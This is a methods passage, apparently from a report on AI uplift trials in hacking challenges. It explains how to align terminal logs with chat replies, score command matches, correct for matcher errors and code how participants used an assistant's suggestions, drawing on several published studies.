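Many people work in several terminals at once, such as running a scan in one while reading files in another. A log ordered by finishing time would list the file reads before the scan, even if the scan started first. GNU's *Bash History Facilities* explains that when a terminal closes, Bash either adds its commands to the end of the shell history file or overwrites the file, depending on a setting. Adding them leaves each terminal's commands in a separate block, in the order the terminals closed, while overwriting can erase the commands from terminals that closed earlier. If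 timestamps were turned on, researchers could use them to put the commands from different blocks in order.

A central log avoids the overwriting but can still mix the two terminals, because the toolset's records don't distinguish between windows open on the same machine. Adding the shell's process number, which differs for each open shell, would let researchers follow each window separately and still see both on the shared timeline.

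### Splitting the session into episodes

Tang and colleagues define an episode in their chat logs as a single user task. Splitting a session into episodes keeps an analyst from linking a command to advice about a different problem just because the two were close in time. An episode in an uplift trial also includes terminal activity, so it may begin or end between two commands with no chat message nearby.

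Pauses are an unreliable guide to where to divide a session. In the 2021 training data, each trainee's median gap between commands averaged 15 seconds, while the mean gap was 73 seconds. People evidently type in bursts and then stop to read or wait. In their analysis of the larger set of training sessions, Švábenský and colleagues (2022) treated gaps of more than 20 minutes as undefined, and called that maximum arbitrary.

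In the invented session, almost six minutes pass between `base64` and `su web`, so a rule that starts a new episode after a five-minute gap would separate them. But the decoded file may have contained the password for the `web` account. In that case, both commands belong to the same subtask, and the participant may just have been slow to recognise the password.

Researchers would do better to start a new episode when the participant turns to a different machine, file or question, and to treat a long pause as a reason to check whether a new episode has begun. This takes judgement, so two people should independently divide the same sample of sessions into episodes, without knowing which participants succeeded. Researchers also need a rule for overlapping episodes, because a scan for one subtask may still be running when the participant starts another.

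Software can then list the candidate replies for each command and their latencies. The list should include every reply that had started to appear before the command began. Replies from earlier episodes can go in a separate column, because people return to old advice. If the list is empty, nothing in the recorded chat can have prompted the command. If it contains several replies, the times alone don't show which one prompted the command, or whether any did.

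### Choosing a time window

Most analyses will limit the list to replies from the last few minutes. In the invented session, a one-minute window includes only `find`, a two-minute window adds `ls -la` and `base64`, and a ten-minute window includes all four. Without the clock correction, a one-minute window would include `ls -la`, which people type all the time, and exclude `find`, which matches the reply exactly.

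A short window works best for commands that people copy straight away. In the university competition, the median time from a suggested command to a message containing its output was 23 seconds. But a short window misses advice that someone uses later, such as the third step of a plan the model gave an hour earlier. Intrusion detection has a similar problem. Heinzl and Nissl describe a detector called CrossGuard that examines activity in 15-minute windows, although the attack steps in its test network were 45 to 75 minutes apart. Other software had to connect those steps.

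A long window includes the late uses, along with a great many coincidences. If replies arrive at random moments at an average rate of $r$ per minute, the chance that at least one falls within the $w$ minutes before an unrelated command is

$$1 - e^{-rw}.$$

If someone receives twelve replies an hour at random times, a command unrelated to the chat has about a 10 per cent chance of following a reply within 30 seconds, 33 per cent within two minutes and 95 per cent within 15 minutes. A reply in the previous 15 minutes is therefore almost no evidence of where a command came from.

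### Testing a window with someone else's replies

Researchers can measure these coincidences by pairing one participant's commands with replies from another participant's session. The first participant never saw those replies, so any match between them and the commands must have another cause. This is a form of permutation test, a standard technique that breaks real pairings to find out how often a pattern appears without them.

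Suppose the software pairs a command with a reply if the reply falls within the window and names the same program. (Comparing the full text would be stricter.) The rule needs a condition besides time, because otherwise the result would depend mostly on how often the other participant used the chat. Matching on program names would miss the `base64` command in the invented session, since the reply mentioned encoded text without naming the program.

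Both participants should be working on the same challenge, and researchers should align their sessions at the start of the same subtask. Replies about a different challenge would rarely name the right programs, so even a poor window would look good. The participants should not be teammates, because teammates may have shared advice. Repeating the test with many partners and averaging the results also helps, since one unusual partner could distort them.

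Here are invented results for 200 commands:

| Window | Commands paired with own replies | Commands paired with another person's replies | Estimated pairs beyond coincidence | Share of own pairs due to coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 28 | 4 | 24 | 13% |
| 2 minutes | 58 | 16 | 46 | 21% |
| 15 minutes | 109 | 70 | 60 | 45% |

The estimate takes slightly more than a subtraction, because some commands with a real connection would also have matched by chance. If $N$ is the number of commands, $O$ the number paired with the participant's own replies and $S$ the number paired with someone else's, the estimated number beyond coincidence is

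$$\frac{O - S}{1 - S/N}.$$

For the two-minute window, this is 42 divided by 0.92, or about 46. The formula assumes that chance matches are equally common among commands with and without a real connection.

The 15-minute window finds 14 more of these pairs than the two-minute window, but nearly half of all its pairs are coincidental. It might still suit a study in which people check every pair by hand, but two minutes would be safer for an automatic count. Researchers should use pilot sessions to choose the window, before they see how it affects the trial's results, and also report the results for a shorter and a longer window.

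Some pairs of a reply and a command will not be coincidences, even though the model didn't influence the command. A participant who gets an error may ask the model about it, then run a command they already had in mind that the reply also names. The test counts this pair as real because another person's replies would rarely fit that moment so well.

Commands from the control arm provide a useful second comparison. Two people in the AI arm may have received the same advice from the same model, so one person's commands may match the other's AI replies more often than they would by chance. Control participants who followed the rules had no assistant, so the rate at which their commands match an AI-arm participant's replies shows how often people working on the same subtask choose the same program without AI help.

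## Matching commands and exploit code to the model's text

A time window produces a list of replies that could have prompted each command, and comparing the text can narrow that list. Software extracts the commands and code from each reply, converts them and the participant's commands to a standard form, and scores how much they overlap. A high score is evidence that the command came from the reply, but it doesn't show whether the participant needed the help. Most of these methods come from research on copied programs, much of it about students' homework.

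### Preparing the text

Chat models usually put commands in code blocks, but not every line of a block is a command. Some lines are comments or sample output, and some commands start with a `$` that stands for the shell prompt. Commands also appear in sentences, such as "run `ls -la` to see hidden files", so the software has to search the prose too.

The terminal log needs similar preparation. A participant may join two of the model's commands with `&&`, which runs the second only if the first succeeds, so the software should split them. On many Linux systems `ll` is a shortcut for a longer `ls` command, so the software also has to replace shortcuts with the full command.

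The next step, normalisation, replaces details that vary between machines with placeholders. Suppose the model suggests `curl http://TARGET_IP:8080/notes.txt`, which downloads a text file, and the participant runs `curl http://10.0.0.5:8000/readme.txt`. Both become `curl http://ADDRESS:PORT/PATH`. The model often lacks the correct address, so a different address isn't evidence that the participant wrote the command without its help.

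Normalisation can also erase the best evidence that a participant used the model's text. If the model guessed that a backup would be at `/var/www/site/config.bak` and the participant went straight to that file, the path is stronger evidence than the rest of the command. Researchers should therefore score the original text as well as the normalised version.

The right matching rules depend on the kind of text. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997) ignored capitalization when they compared web pages. But capitalization can change what a shell command does. For example, `grep -l` lists the files that contain a word, while `grep -L` lists the files that don't.

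Finally, the software splits each command into tokens, which here means the program name, each option and each argument. It should separate combined options, so that `-la` becomes `-l` and `-a`.

### Scoring short commands

An exact match requires the two lists of tokens to be identical. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025), one of the closest precedents for joining a chat to code, applies this test to whole lines. It uses ChatGPT conversations that programmers had linked to in their code changes, and searches the lines added in each change for lines that ChatGPT generated. It assumes that programmers copied and pasted every matching line, because ChatGPT had no known direct connection to their programming tools. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual line but much less so for `import os`, which appears in many Python scripts. The test also misses any line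 that the programmer altered.

Edit distance allows for alterations. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of tokens into the other. Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, convert it into a ratio,

$$\frac{\max(|A|,|B|) - d(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)},$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of tokens and $d(A,B)$ is the edit distance. Identical commands score 1.

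Containment is the share of one text that also appears in the other. Princeton University's course notes define the containment of $A$ in $B$ as

$$C(A,B) = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A)|},$$

where $S(A)$ is the set of distinct pieces in $A$. The pieces can be single tokens or, to take account of their order, short runs of them.

The table shows scores for four commands that a participant might enter after the model suggests `grep -r "flag" .`, which becomes the tokens `grep`, `-r`, `flag` and `PATH`. Containment is the share of these tokens that the participant's command includes.

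| Command entered | Tokens after normalisation | Exact match | Edit-distance ratio | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grep -r "flag" notes` | `grep`, `-r`, `flag`, `PATH` | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `grep -ri "flag" notes` | `grep`, `-r`, `-i`, `flag`, `PATH` | No | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| `grep -r "flag" . > results.txt` | `grep`, `-r`, `flag`, `PATH`, `>`, `PATH` | No | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| `find . -name "flag"` | `find`, `PATH`, `-name`, `flag` | No | 0.00 | 0.50 |

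Containment ignores additions, so it works well when people take a suggested command and add an option or save the results to a file. But it also gives the `find` command a score of one half for sharing a search word and a placeholder. Excluding placeholders and requiring the same program name would remove most matches like this.

For files, containment depends on the direction of the comparison. If a participant pastes the model's 60-line script into a file that is then 600 lines long, the file contains 100 per cent of the script, while the script contains about 10 per cent of the file. The first figure measures how much of the model's code the participant kept, and the second measures how much of the file could have come from the model.

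### Fingerprinting longer code

Single tokens are too common to reveal much about a script, so software compares k-grams, which are runs of $k$ consecutive characters or tokens. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) explains how to reduce a text to a small selection of its k-grams without missing any long copied passage. MOSS, a plagiarism-detection service for programming courses, uses a version of this method.

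They demonstrate it on a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run". Removing the spaces, punctuation and capitals leaves 21 characters, which contain 17 overlapping 5-grams, starting with `adoru`, `dorun` and `orunr`. A hash function turns each 5-gram into a number, and identical 5-grams always get the same number. The first nine numbers are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98 and 8.

The software then slides a window of four numbers along the list and keeps the smallest number in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. The first three windows all select the same 17. The fourth contains 17, 98, 50 and 17, so it selects the later 17. The sixth is the first to contain the 8, so it selects that. The list for the whole line has 17 numbers in total, and the software keeps five of them as the text's fingerprints.

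Two texts that share a long passage also share the windows inside it, so the software selects the same fingerprints from both. With windows of $w$ numbers, it finds every shared passage of at least $w + k - 1$ characters (eight in this example) and ignores any shorter than $k$ characters. Keeping every fourth number would be simpler, but adding one character at the top of a file would shift all later positions and could leave the two texts with no fingerprints in common.

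A trial rarely needs the space that winnowing saves. One participant's chat and file snapshots are small enough for software to compare every k-gram, so winnowing is useful mainly for comparing many sessions with each other or with a large collection of public code. The choice of $k$ matters in either case. Schleimer and colleagues report a sharp threshold, where most matches look like copying at one value of $k$ but many obvious false matches appear at a slightly smaller value. Their evidence is informal, and the threshold varies with the type of document, so researchers would have to find their own in pilot sessions.

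### What renaming and rewriting do to a match

If a participant changes `result` to `output` throughout a script, software can easily handle the renaming by replacing every variable name with the same constant before comparing. An early version of MOSS used a more elaborate technique, but Schleimer and colleagues found that a single constant worked just as well if they increased $k$ by one.

Rewriting reduces similarity much more. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) automatically disguised student programs and compared them with the originals using JPlag, a widely used token-based plagiarism detector. The table gives the range of median similarities across their datasets.

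| Change to the program | Median similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Adding lines that have no effect | 5–20% |
| Restructuring the code automatically | 14–35% |
| Having GPT-4 rewrite it | 20–67% |

Many of the disguised copies scored little higher than unrelated student programs for the same assignments, which had median similarities of 0 to 16 per cent.

Participants in an uplift trial have no reason to disguise what they copy, so their scripts should usually score higher than this. But some ordinary repairs also lower the score. For example, adding `print` statements throughout a script to find a fault breaks one long match into many short ones. Sağlam and Schmid tested a remedy that joins neighbouring matches across small gaps. It raised the median scores for the GPT-4 rewrites to between 23 and 84 per cent, and those for unrelated programs by less than seven percentage points.

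They also had GPT-4 write programs from the assignment text alone. Pairs of these programs had median similarities of 20 to 33 per cent, compared with 0 to 6 per cent for pairs written by students. Two answers from one model can therefore look related even when nobody copied either. A participant's script that is 30 per cent similar to the trial assistant's reply might have come from a private AI account.

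Short k-grams survive rewriting better than long ones. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) had three language models rewrite 352 Java files, then compared the compiled instructions of the versions that still worked. Their accuracy score combines the share of rewritten copies the software detected with the share of unrelated programs it correctly rejected. Runs of two instructions scored highest, at 0.830, runs of three scored 0.822, and longer runs scored progressively lower. Single instructions scored lowest because unrelated programs share so many of them.

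These are best-case scores, because Fedorov and colleagues chose each threshold using the same data they scored. Their unrelated files also came from different projects. In a trial, everyone writes code for the same few tasks, so chance similarities are more likely and researchers would probably need longer runs.

### Language models as matchers

A language model can recognise that two scripts do the same job even if they share few tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested five models with four prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on pairs of competition programs. In half the pairs, both programs solved the same problem. With its best prompt, o3-mini found 89.1 per cent of these matching pairs and made no false matches.

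The results were much worse on a second dataset, drawn from open-source software. o3-mini's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1, was 0.52 lower on average. Scores also depended on the prompt. On the competition programs, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.832 with one prompt and 0.345 with another. Most models gave the same answer in all five runs for over 90 per cent of pairs, but Llama 3.1 changed its answer for at least 40 per cent.

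Newer models may well do better. But the labels in these datasets record whether two programs do the same job, not whether one was copied from the other. Two scripts that find backup files count as a match even if two people wrote them independently. In an uplift trial, researchers would have to prompt the model to judge whether the participant's command came from the reply, and measure the model's errors on their own data. Zhu and colleagues did not test shell commands or chat replies.

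They recommend using conventional tools first so that a language model has fewer pairs to judge. In a trial, software could accept long exact matches and pass altered scripts to the model.

### Commands that everyone types

In the invented session, the reply contains `find /var/www -name "*.bak"` and `ls -la`, and the participant runs both. Both are exact matches, but `ls -la` is so common that the participant would probably have typed it anyway. Similarly, *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) notes that plagiarism detectors produce false positives on short or simple assignments.

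Researchers can use the control arm to give common commands less weight. Suppose that 4 per cent of control sessions contain the `find` command and 95 per cent contain `ls -la`. The weight of each match is the logarithm of one divided by this share:

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.04} \approx 3.2 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.05.$$

The `find` match then counts about 63 times as much as the `ls -la` match.

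The formula compares how likely a participant is to run a command if they copied from the reply with how likely they are to run it if they didn't. It assumes that someone who copies is certain to run the command, and that someone who doesn't is as likely to run it as a control participant. Under these assumptions, copying makes the `find` command 25 times as likely, but `ls -la` only 1.05 times as likely. Researchers can add the logarithms of these ratios to combine evidence from several commands if the commands are independent, but they often aren't, because a person who knows one `find` command probably knows others.

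A small control arm makes the weights uncertain. In an arm of 50 people, 4 per cent is two people. One more person running the command would lower its weight to 2.8, and one fewer would raise it to 3.9. A command that no control participant ran would have an infinite weight. Adding half a session to the count of sessions containing the command, and one to the total, gives it a weight of 4.6 instead.

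Researchers should calculate the share from text normalised to the same level as the text used for matching. For example, 4 per cent of control sessions might contain this exact `find` command, while 40 per cent contain some search for files by name. If the software matched only the general form, the weight should be 0.9 instead of 3.2.

The share of sessions also ignores timing. People tend to run `ls -la` when they first enter a folder, which is also when the model is likely to suggest the command. A weight that assumes random timing would therefore be too high. If someone ran the command ten times at random moments in a four-hour session, the chance of finding it in a particular two-minute window would be about 8 per cent, which gives a weight of 2.5. The fairest comparison is the share of control participants who ran the command soon after reaching the same point in the task.

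### Text that the model repeated

Some of the model's text may come from the challenge or the participant. If the instructions give `/var/www` as the location of the website's files, both the model and the participant will use this path, so finding it in both records is not evidence that the participant copied it from the model.

The plagiarism detector MOSS can fingerprint code that a teacher hands out to the whole class, then discard any matches with it. Researchers could do the same with the challenge descriptions, help pages and scripts they supply. They should discard only the matching part of a command, because the `-name "*.bak"` in the `find` command may still have come from the model's reply even if the rest matches supplied text.

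A match is harder to attribute when the participant's own prompt already contained most of the command. Suppose someone mistypes a path as `/var/ww`, gets an error and pastes the whole `find` command into the chat. The model returns it with `/var/www`, and the corrected command finds the file. Discarding the match would miss the model's correction, which may have been decisive. Counting it in full would attribute the whole command to the model.

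Software should compare each reply with the earlier prompts, mark what the model added or changed, and look for those changes in the commands that follow. It has to use the original text, because normalisation would replace the old and new versions of a path with the same placeholder. It should also search the terminal log from before the reply, since people don't always paste what they have already tried.

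Public write-ups of how people solved a challenge are harder to rule out. The model may repeat one from its training data or a web search while the participant has the same page open in a browser. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches for web pages containing code similar to a model's output, and states that similarity does not guarantee the code came from the page.

An odd comment or misspelled variable name that appears in only one possible source may show where the code came from. A recorded copy event is stronger evidence. Without either, researchers should record the source as unknown. They can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing new challenges that have no published solutions.

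### How matching errors change the count

To count copied commands, researchers have to choose the score above which a command and a passage of the model's text count as a match. Sağlam and Schmid object to fixed thresholds in tests of plagiarism detectors because scores vary between datasets and people tend to choose a threshold after seeing the results. Researchers can reduce these problems by using pilot sessions to set separate thresholds for short commands and scripts.

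Even a fairly accurate matcher can give a misleading total. Suppose participants ran 1,000 commands and copied 200 of them from the model's text. If the matcher flags 90 per cent of the copied commands (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 90 per cent of the others (its specificity), it flags 180 copied commands and 80 others. The reported total is 260, of which only 69 per cent were actually copied.

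The total is too high because uncopied commands far outnumber copied ones. If participants had copied 800 commands, the same matcher would flag 720 of them and 20 that they hadn't copied, or 740 in total. The matcher therefore overestimates light copying and underestimates heavy copying, which makes participants look more alike than they are.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction to language models that grade answers, and it also works for matchers. If $p$ is the share of commands flagged, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the estimated share that participants copied is

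$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.26 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.20,$$

or 200 commands. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the 80 false matches, so researchers who want to study particular commands still have to check them by hand.

### Calibrating the matcher by hand

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a random sample of commands as copied or not. They should see the paste events and file snapshots but not the matcher's decisions. The sample must include commands that the matcher rejected. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025) describes a dataset in which experts had assessed how many of the detected matches were correct, but nobody knew how many matches the models had missed. Sensitivity alone is also inadequate, because a matcher that flags every command has a sensitivity of 100 per cent.

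In the example, a random sample of 200 labelled commands would contain about 40 that participants copied and 160 that they didn't. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 138 to 262 for the total number copied. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because any error in the false-match rate affects all 800 commands that participants didn't copy.

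The true interval would be wider, because the formula treats commands as independent when one person's commands tend to resemble each other. Researchers can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole participants instead of single commands.

One set of labels may not suit everyone. Novices might paste commands unchanged, while experts edit them first, which makes their copying harder to detect. Here are invented figures for two groups within the AI arm:

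| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Commands actually copied | 30% | 35% |
| Matcher's sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| Matcher's specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Commands flagged | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Estimate assuming 90% sensitivity for both | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| Estimate using each group's own sensitivity | 30% | 35% |

Experts copied more, but the shared correction makes it look as if novices copied more. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data when comparing two language models' answers to biology questions. Using the same error rates for both models gave a clearly negative difference in accuracy, although the true difference was positive.

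Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, separately for each group. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any error. In the example with 1,000 commands, J is 0.8, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes 1.25 points in the estimate. With a J of 0.1, the same error would become ten points. One of the judges in the biology test had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's.

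A language model used as a matcher may also make different errors on an expert's edited commands than on text pasted straight from the chat. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that every model it tested as a judge underestimated the correctness of human-written code, with a large effect size. The evidence is indirect, because judging correctness is a different task from matching. Still, researchers who plan to compare novices with experts should label a separate sample for each group, even though this doubles the work.

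## Classing how participants used a reply

A text match can show that a command probably came from the model, but people also use replies in other ways. They may use a reply to fix a failed command, take an idea from it and write the command themselves, or read it and do something else. To count these uses, researchers need a coding scheme, which is a fixed set of classes with a written test for each. Studies of students and competitors in hacking have coded chats this way, but mainly to describe the conversations rather than the commands that followed.

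### Eight classes and their tests

A scheme for an uplift trial could have these classes:

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Copied | The command matches text in an earlier reply, apart from details the participant had to fill in, such as an address. A paste record, or the command's rarity in the control arm, makes coincidence unlikely. |
| Copied and edited | The same evidence ties the command to the reply, but the participant changed an option, a search term or the order of the steps. |
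| Idea followed | A reply proposed the step before the participant took or mentioned it, and the participant wrote their own command to carry it out. |
| Used to repair an error | A command or script failed, the participant asked about it, and the next version contains a change that the reply suggested. |
| Rejected | The participant turned the suggestion down in the chat, or entered it in the terminal and deleted it without running it. |
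| Ignored | By the end of the session, the participant had neither acted on the suggestion nor commented on it. |
| No link | No earlier reply contains the command or proposes the step, or the participant had already taken the step before the reply. |
| Undecidable | The records fit more than one class, or the record that would settle the question is missing. |

Coders have to go through each session twice, once to class the commands in the terminal log and once to class each suggestion in the AI's replies, because a rejected or ignored suggestion has no command in the log. They should count refusals separately, since a refusal offers nothing to use.

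Some events pass more than one test. For example, a participant who pastes a corrected command has both copied it and used it to repair an error. Without a rule for these cases, such as always choosing repair, two careful coders will class the same event differently.

Coders also need the option to mark a case as undecidable. Suppose they class 60 of 200 commands as copied and 40 as undecidable. If they classed the other 160 correctly, participants copied between 30 and 50 per cent of the commands. If coders had to decide on all 200, the result would be a single figure that hides this range.

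### The invented session, classed

Suppose the participant in the invented session wrote, "I'm on the web server now. What should I look for?" and the reply suggested the first two commands in the table.

| Command | Class | Who proposed the step | Who wrote the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find /var/www -name "*.bak"` | Copied | Model | Model |
| `ls -la` | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
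| `base64 -d /var/www/site/config.bak` | Idea followed | Model | Participant |
| `su web` | No link | Participant | Participant |

The `find` command matches the reply exactly and is rare in the control arm. `ls -la` also matches exactly, but nearly everyone types it, so only a paste record could show how to class it.

The reply suggested looking for encoded text without mentioning `base64`, and the participant hadn't decoded anything before. This meets the test for an idea followed, even if an experienced person would have recognised the encoding on sight.

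No reply mentioned switching accounts, so `su web` isn't linked to any reply. The participant may have found the password in a file that the copied `find` command located, but the classes cover only direct use of a reply, so researchers have to trace indirect dependence separately.

The last two columns record who proposed the step and who wrote the command, because the class can be the same whether the model chose the step or supplied only its wording. In the earlier example of the mistyped path `/var/ww`, the class is repair, the participant proposed the step, and the participant and the model both wrote the command.

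The prompt doesn't always show who proposed a step, because models volunteer advice. In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, the coder found 949 instances of the assistant suggesting next steps unasked, in 2,299 messages, about half of which were presumably replies. Recording the proposer for each suggestion is therefore safer than recording one for each reply.

The proposer can also change during a session while the writer stays the same. Early in the competition, less experienced participants were more likely to ask which command would produce a particular output. Later, or on harder challenges, they were more likely to ask, "What should I try next?" The model might write the command in both cases, but it chooses the step only in the second. Higher-scoring teams did the reverse, giving the model whole challenges at first and smaller subtasks later.

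### Chats from a live competition

Tang and colleagues' study is probably the most detailed account of how people use an assistant while hacking. Its 41 participants had 24 hours to attempt 17 newly written challenges. They used CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built to give access to Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers collected 168 chat logs, containing 2,299 messages, from 38 participants.

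One trained coder read random samples of the logs and added codes until 50 consecutive user messages required no new ones. The coder then refined the codes on 40 logs and finalized the list. The 72 codes and subcodes cover topics such as prompt quality, the model's errors, who was leading, and whether the task succeeded. The process took more than 170 hours, or over four minutes per message.

Before the competition, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, participants most often delegated, typically by pasting in the full challenge text with an instruction such as "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38 per cent, compared with an average of 16 per cent for three other patterns: refining a solution together, asking the model to confirm an answer, and asking for several suggestions and rejecting some. The 38 per cent is the median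 of participants' individual rates, not a share of all messages. Tang and colleagues calculated it this way so that a few people with very long chats wouldn't dominate.

Most participants had also said they preferred to understand commands and code before running them. But the median time between a suggested command or piece of code and the message with its output was 23 seconds, which suggests that they rarely spent long doing so. When the model volunteered a next step, the median time until the participant approved it or carried it out was 14 seconds. Participants reviewed and then rejected a suggested command in under 1 per cent of cases. The person who wrote the challenges, who reviewed six of the logs, thought participants were in effect serving as an interface between the model and the computer.

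### What terminal logs would have added

CTFriend recorded messages but not commands, so Tang and colleagues inferred from the chat that participants had run something. A message containing a command's output is good evidence that the participant ran the command. But someone whose command succeeded may have had no reason to report it, so the absence of such a message is poor evidence that they ran nothing.

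The 23-second median therefore includes the time participants spent running the command and copying its output back, so they must have started the command sooner. It also covers only suggestions that led to a message with output. If a participant studied a command for five minutes, ran it and moved on without writing anything, the median doesn't include that command. Terminal logs would give a starting time for every command, whether or not the participant mentioned it.

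The rejection rate is probably too low for a similar reason. A participant who distrusts a command can skip it without saying so in the chat. Of the eight classes, ignored suggestions are the hardest to find without a terminal log, and even with a log, some silent rejections would look identical to them.

The chats often didn't show how a task ended, either. The coder recorded 212 successes and 230 failures. Another 221 tasks, a third of the total, had clearly ended but with an unknown result. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62 per cent of their tasks and less experienced ones in 27 per cent, but these rates leave out the unknown results, which may include people who got what they needed and stopped writing. Command output and flag submissions could settle many of these cases.

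### A course that sent terminal history with every question

Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, came closer to a joined record of chat and terminal activity. They followed 309 students through a semester of an introductory cybersecurity course at a US university, where they solved CTF-style challenges on closed Linux systems. An AI tutor running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had instructions to guide the students with questions and not give answers. Each query normally went to the tutor with the student's latest saved file and terminal history, including output. The students sent 142,526 queries in 25,261 conversations, with at most one conversation per student for each challenge.

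Researchers could use such data to class individual replies by comparing the terminal history sent with one query to the history sent with the next, which would show what the student ran in between. Commands entered after the last query, which might include the successful one, would be missing. Tompkins and colleagues used the history to help interpret the queries, and linked each conversation as a whole to whether the student completed the challenge.

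The researchers sorted the queries into seven types, such as asking the tutor to check or fix something (34.7 per cent) and asking how to implement a step (17.2 per cent). Just over half the conversations had three queries or fewer, and these were labelled Short. The researchers divided the rest into two groups, using a statistical model of the order in which query types tend to follow each other. Reactive conversations tended to begin with general confusion and continue with pasted code and errors. Proactive conversations tended to begin with a focused question and move between checking, implementing and understanding.

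Students completed the challenge in 94.6 per cent of Short conversations, 90.7 per cent of Proactive ones and 87.5 per cent of Reactive ones. The gap between Proactive and Reactive grew from less than one percentage point in the introductory module to 14.3 points in the most advanced, although it wasn't statistically significant in any single module.

These rates come from observational data, which Tompkins and colleagues say can't separate correlation from causation. Short conversations probably did well partly because students stop asking questions once they solve the challenge. Students who favour the Proactive style may also be stronger to begin with, so the researchers compared each student's Proactive conversations with the same student's Reactive ones. A student was about 1.3 percentage points more likely to complete the challenge in a Proactive conversation. Even this comparison doesn't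 isolate the effect of style, because people tend to ask sharper questions about topics they already understand.

Students who had at least two conversations with the tutor in a module got about the same grades as those who had one or none.

Linking whole conversations to results also doesn't show whether the tutor's advice contributed to the result. A student could ask two questions, ignore both answers and solve the challenge alone, and the data would still contain a completed Short conversation. Classing the commands would show that the student had ignored the advice.

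Only 3.5 per cent of the students' queries asked for a full solution. The delegation rate in the competition was 38 per cent, but the two figures count different things, and the tutor usually resisted requests for full solutions. In a sample of 379 final replies, 15 per cent gave a solution, 46 per cent told the student what to do without giving the solution away, and 27 per cent broke the problem into steps or explained a concept. People using a tutor like this have less to copy and more ideas to follow, so if the classes differ between two trials, the cause may be the assistants' instructions rather than the participants.

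### Asking participants to annotate their own chats

Participants can sometimes explain how they used a reply when the records don't show it. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, asked 16 computer science students in China to bring recent chats and paste them into Word documents, one for each purpose. The students used Word comments to mark which parts of the replies they had copied, with or without small edits, and which they had used only to support their learning. They also explained why and described what they did next. The researchers collected 50 annotated chats and interviewed the students about them in the same sessions, which lasted about 90 minutes.

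The annotations describe uses that a chat transcript alone wouldn't reveal. Of nine students working on programming projects, six copied code and changed only details such as file paths, then returned to the model with error messages until the code ran. The other three were more selective. One, working on a machine-learning project, copied the code for loading data but wrote the more complex parts himself.

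In an uplift trial, the same method could help show whether a participant took `ls -la` from the reply. The participant might say that they always type it on entering a folder, or that they had never seen it before. They could also explain why they passed over a suggestion, which would show whether they silently rejected it or hadn't read that far.

Lin and colleagues had no activity logs to check the annotations against, and the students had chosen which chats to bring. A check against logs is useful because students' reports of their own use can conflict with them. In the security course, 16 of the 309 students said in an end-of-semester survey that they had never used the tutor, although the logs contained at least one conversation for each of them.

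People also forget which parts of joint work were theirs. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that using AI in creative work made participants worse at remembering where their ideas, and the texts developing those ideas, came from. They remembered the sources of ideas less well than the sources of texts. When they forgot a source, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and texts to the AI, and they were overconfident. They were least accurate when the AI had helped with only the ideas or only the text.

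That study didn't involve hacking, but if the same errors occur in a cyber trial, participants will tend to claim steps that the model proposed. Their memory of who wrote a command should be more reliable, and researchers can check it against a paste record. The mixed case is also common in a trial, since participants often choose the step and have the model write the command. This is another reason to code who proposed the step separately from who wrote the command, and to rely on the transcript for who proposed it wherever the transcript is clear.

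Participants should annotate their sessions soon afterward, with the terminal recording on the screen beside the chat, and before they see how the researchers classed anything. Their annotations can establish what they remember doing and the reasons they give for it. If asked "Would you have thought of this without the assistant?", they can only guess, and those who tend to claim the model's ideas as their own will probably overestimate what they would have thought of alone.

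### Human and language-model coders

A class is useful only if other coders would also choose it. Tang and colleagues had one coder, so they tested instead whether that person's decisions were stable. After 21 days, the coder recoded 50 randomly chosen logs without seeing the earlier labels. Positive agreement between the two passes was 0.74. This measure is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels in both passes. If each pass had applied a code 100 times, the two passes would share 74 labels.

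Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this measures consistency, not correctness, and that one person's habits may have influenced the coding. A coder who mistakes every quick reply for blind copying will probably make the same mistake three weeks later.

Using two coders reduces this risk. Tompkins and colleagues had two people independently code queries in rounds of 500, settling disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. After eight rounds, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, had reached 0.84. Its formula is

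$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

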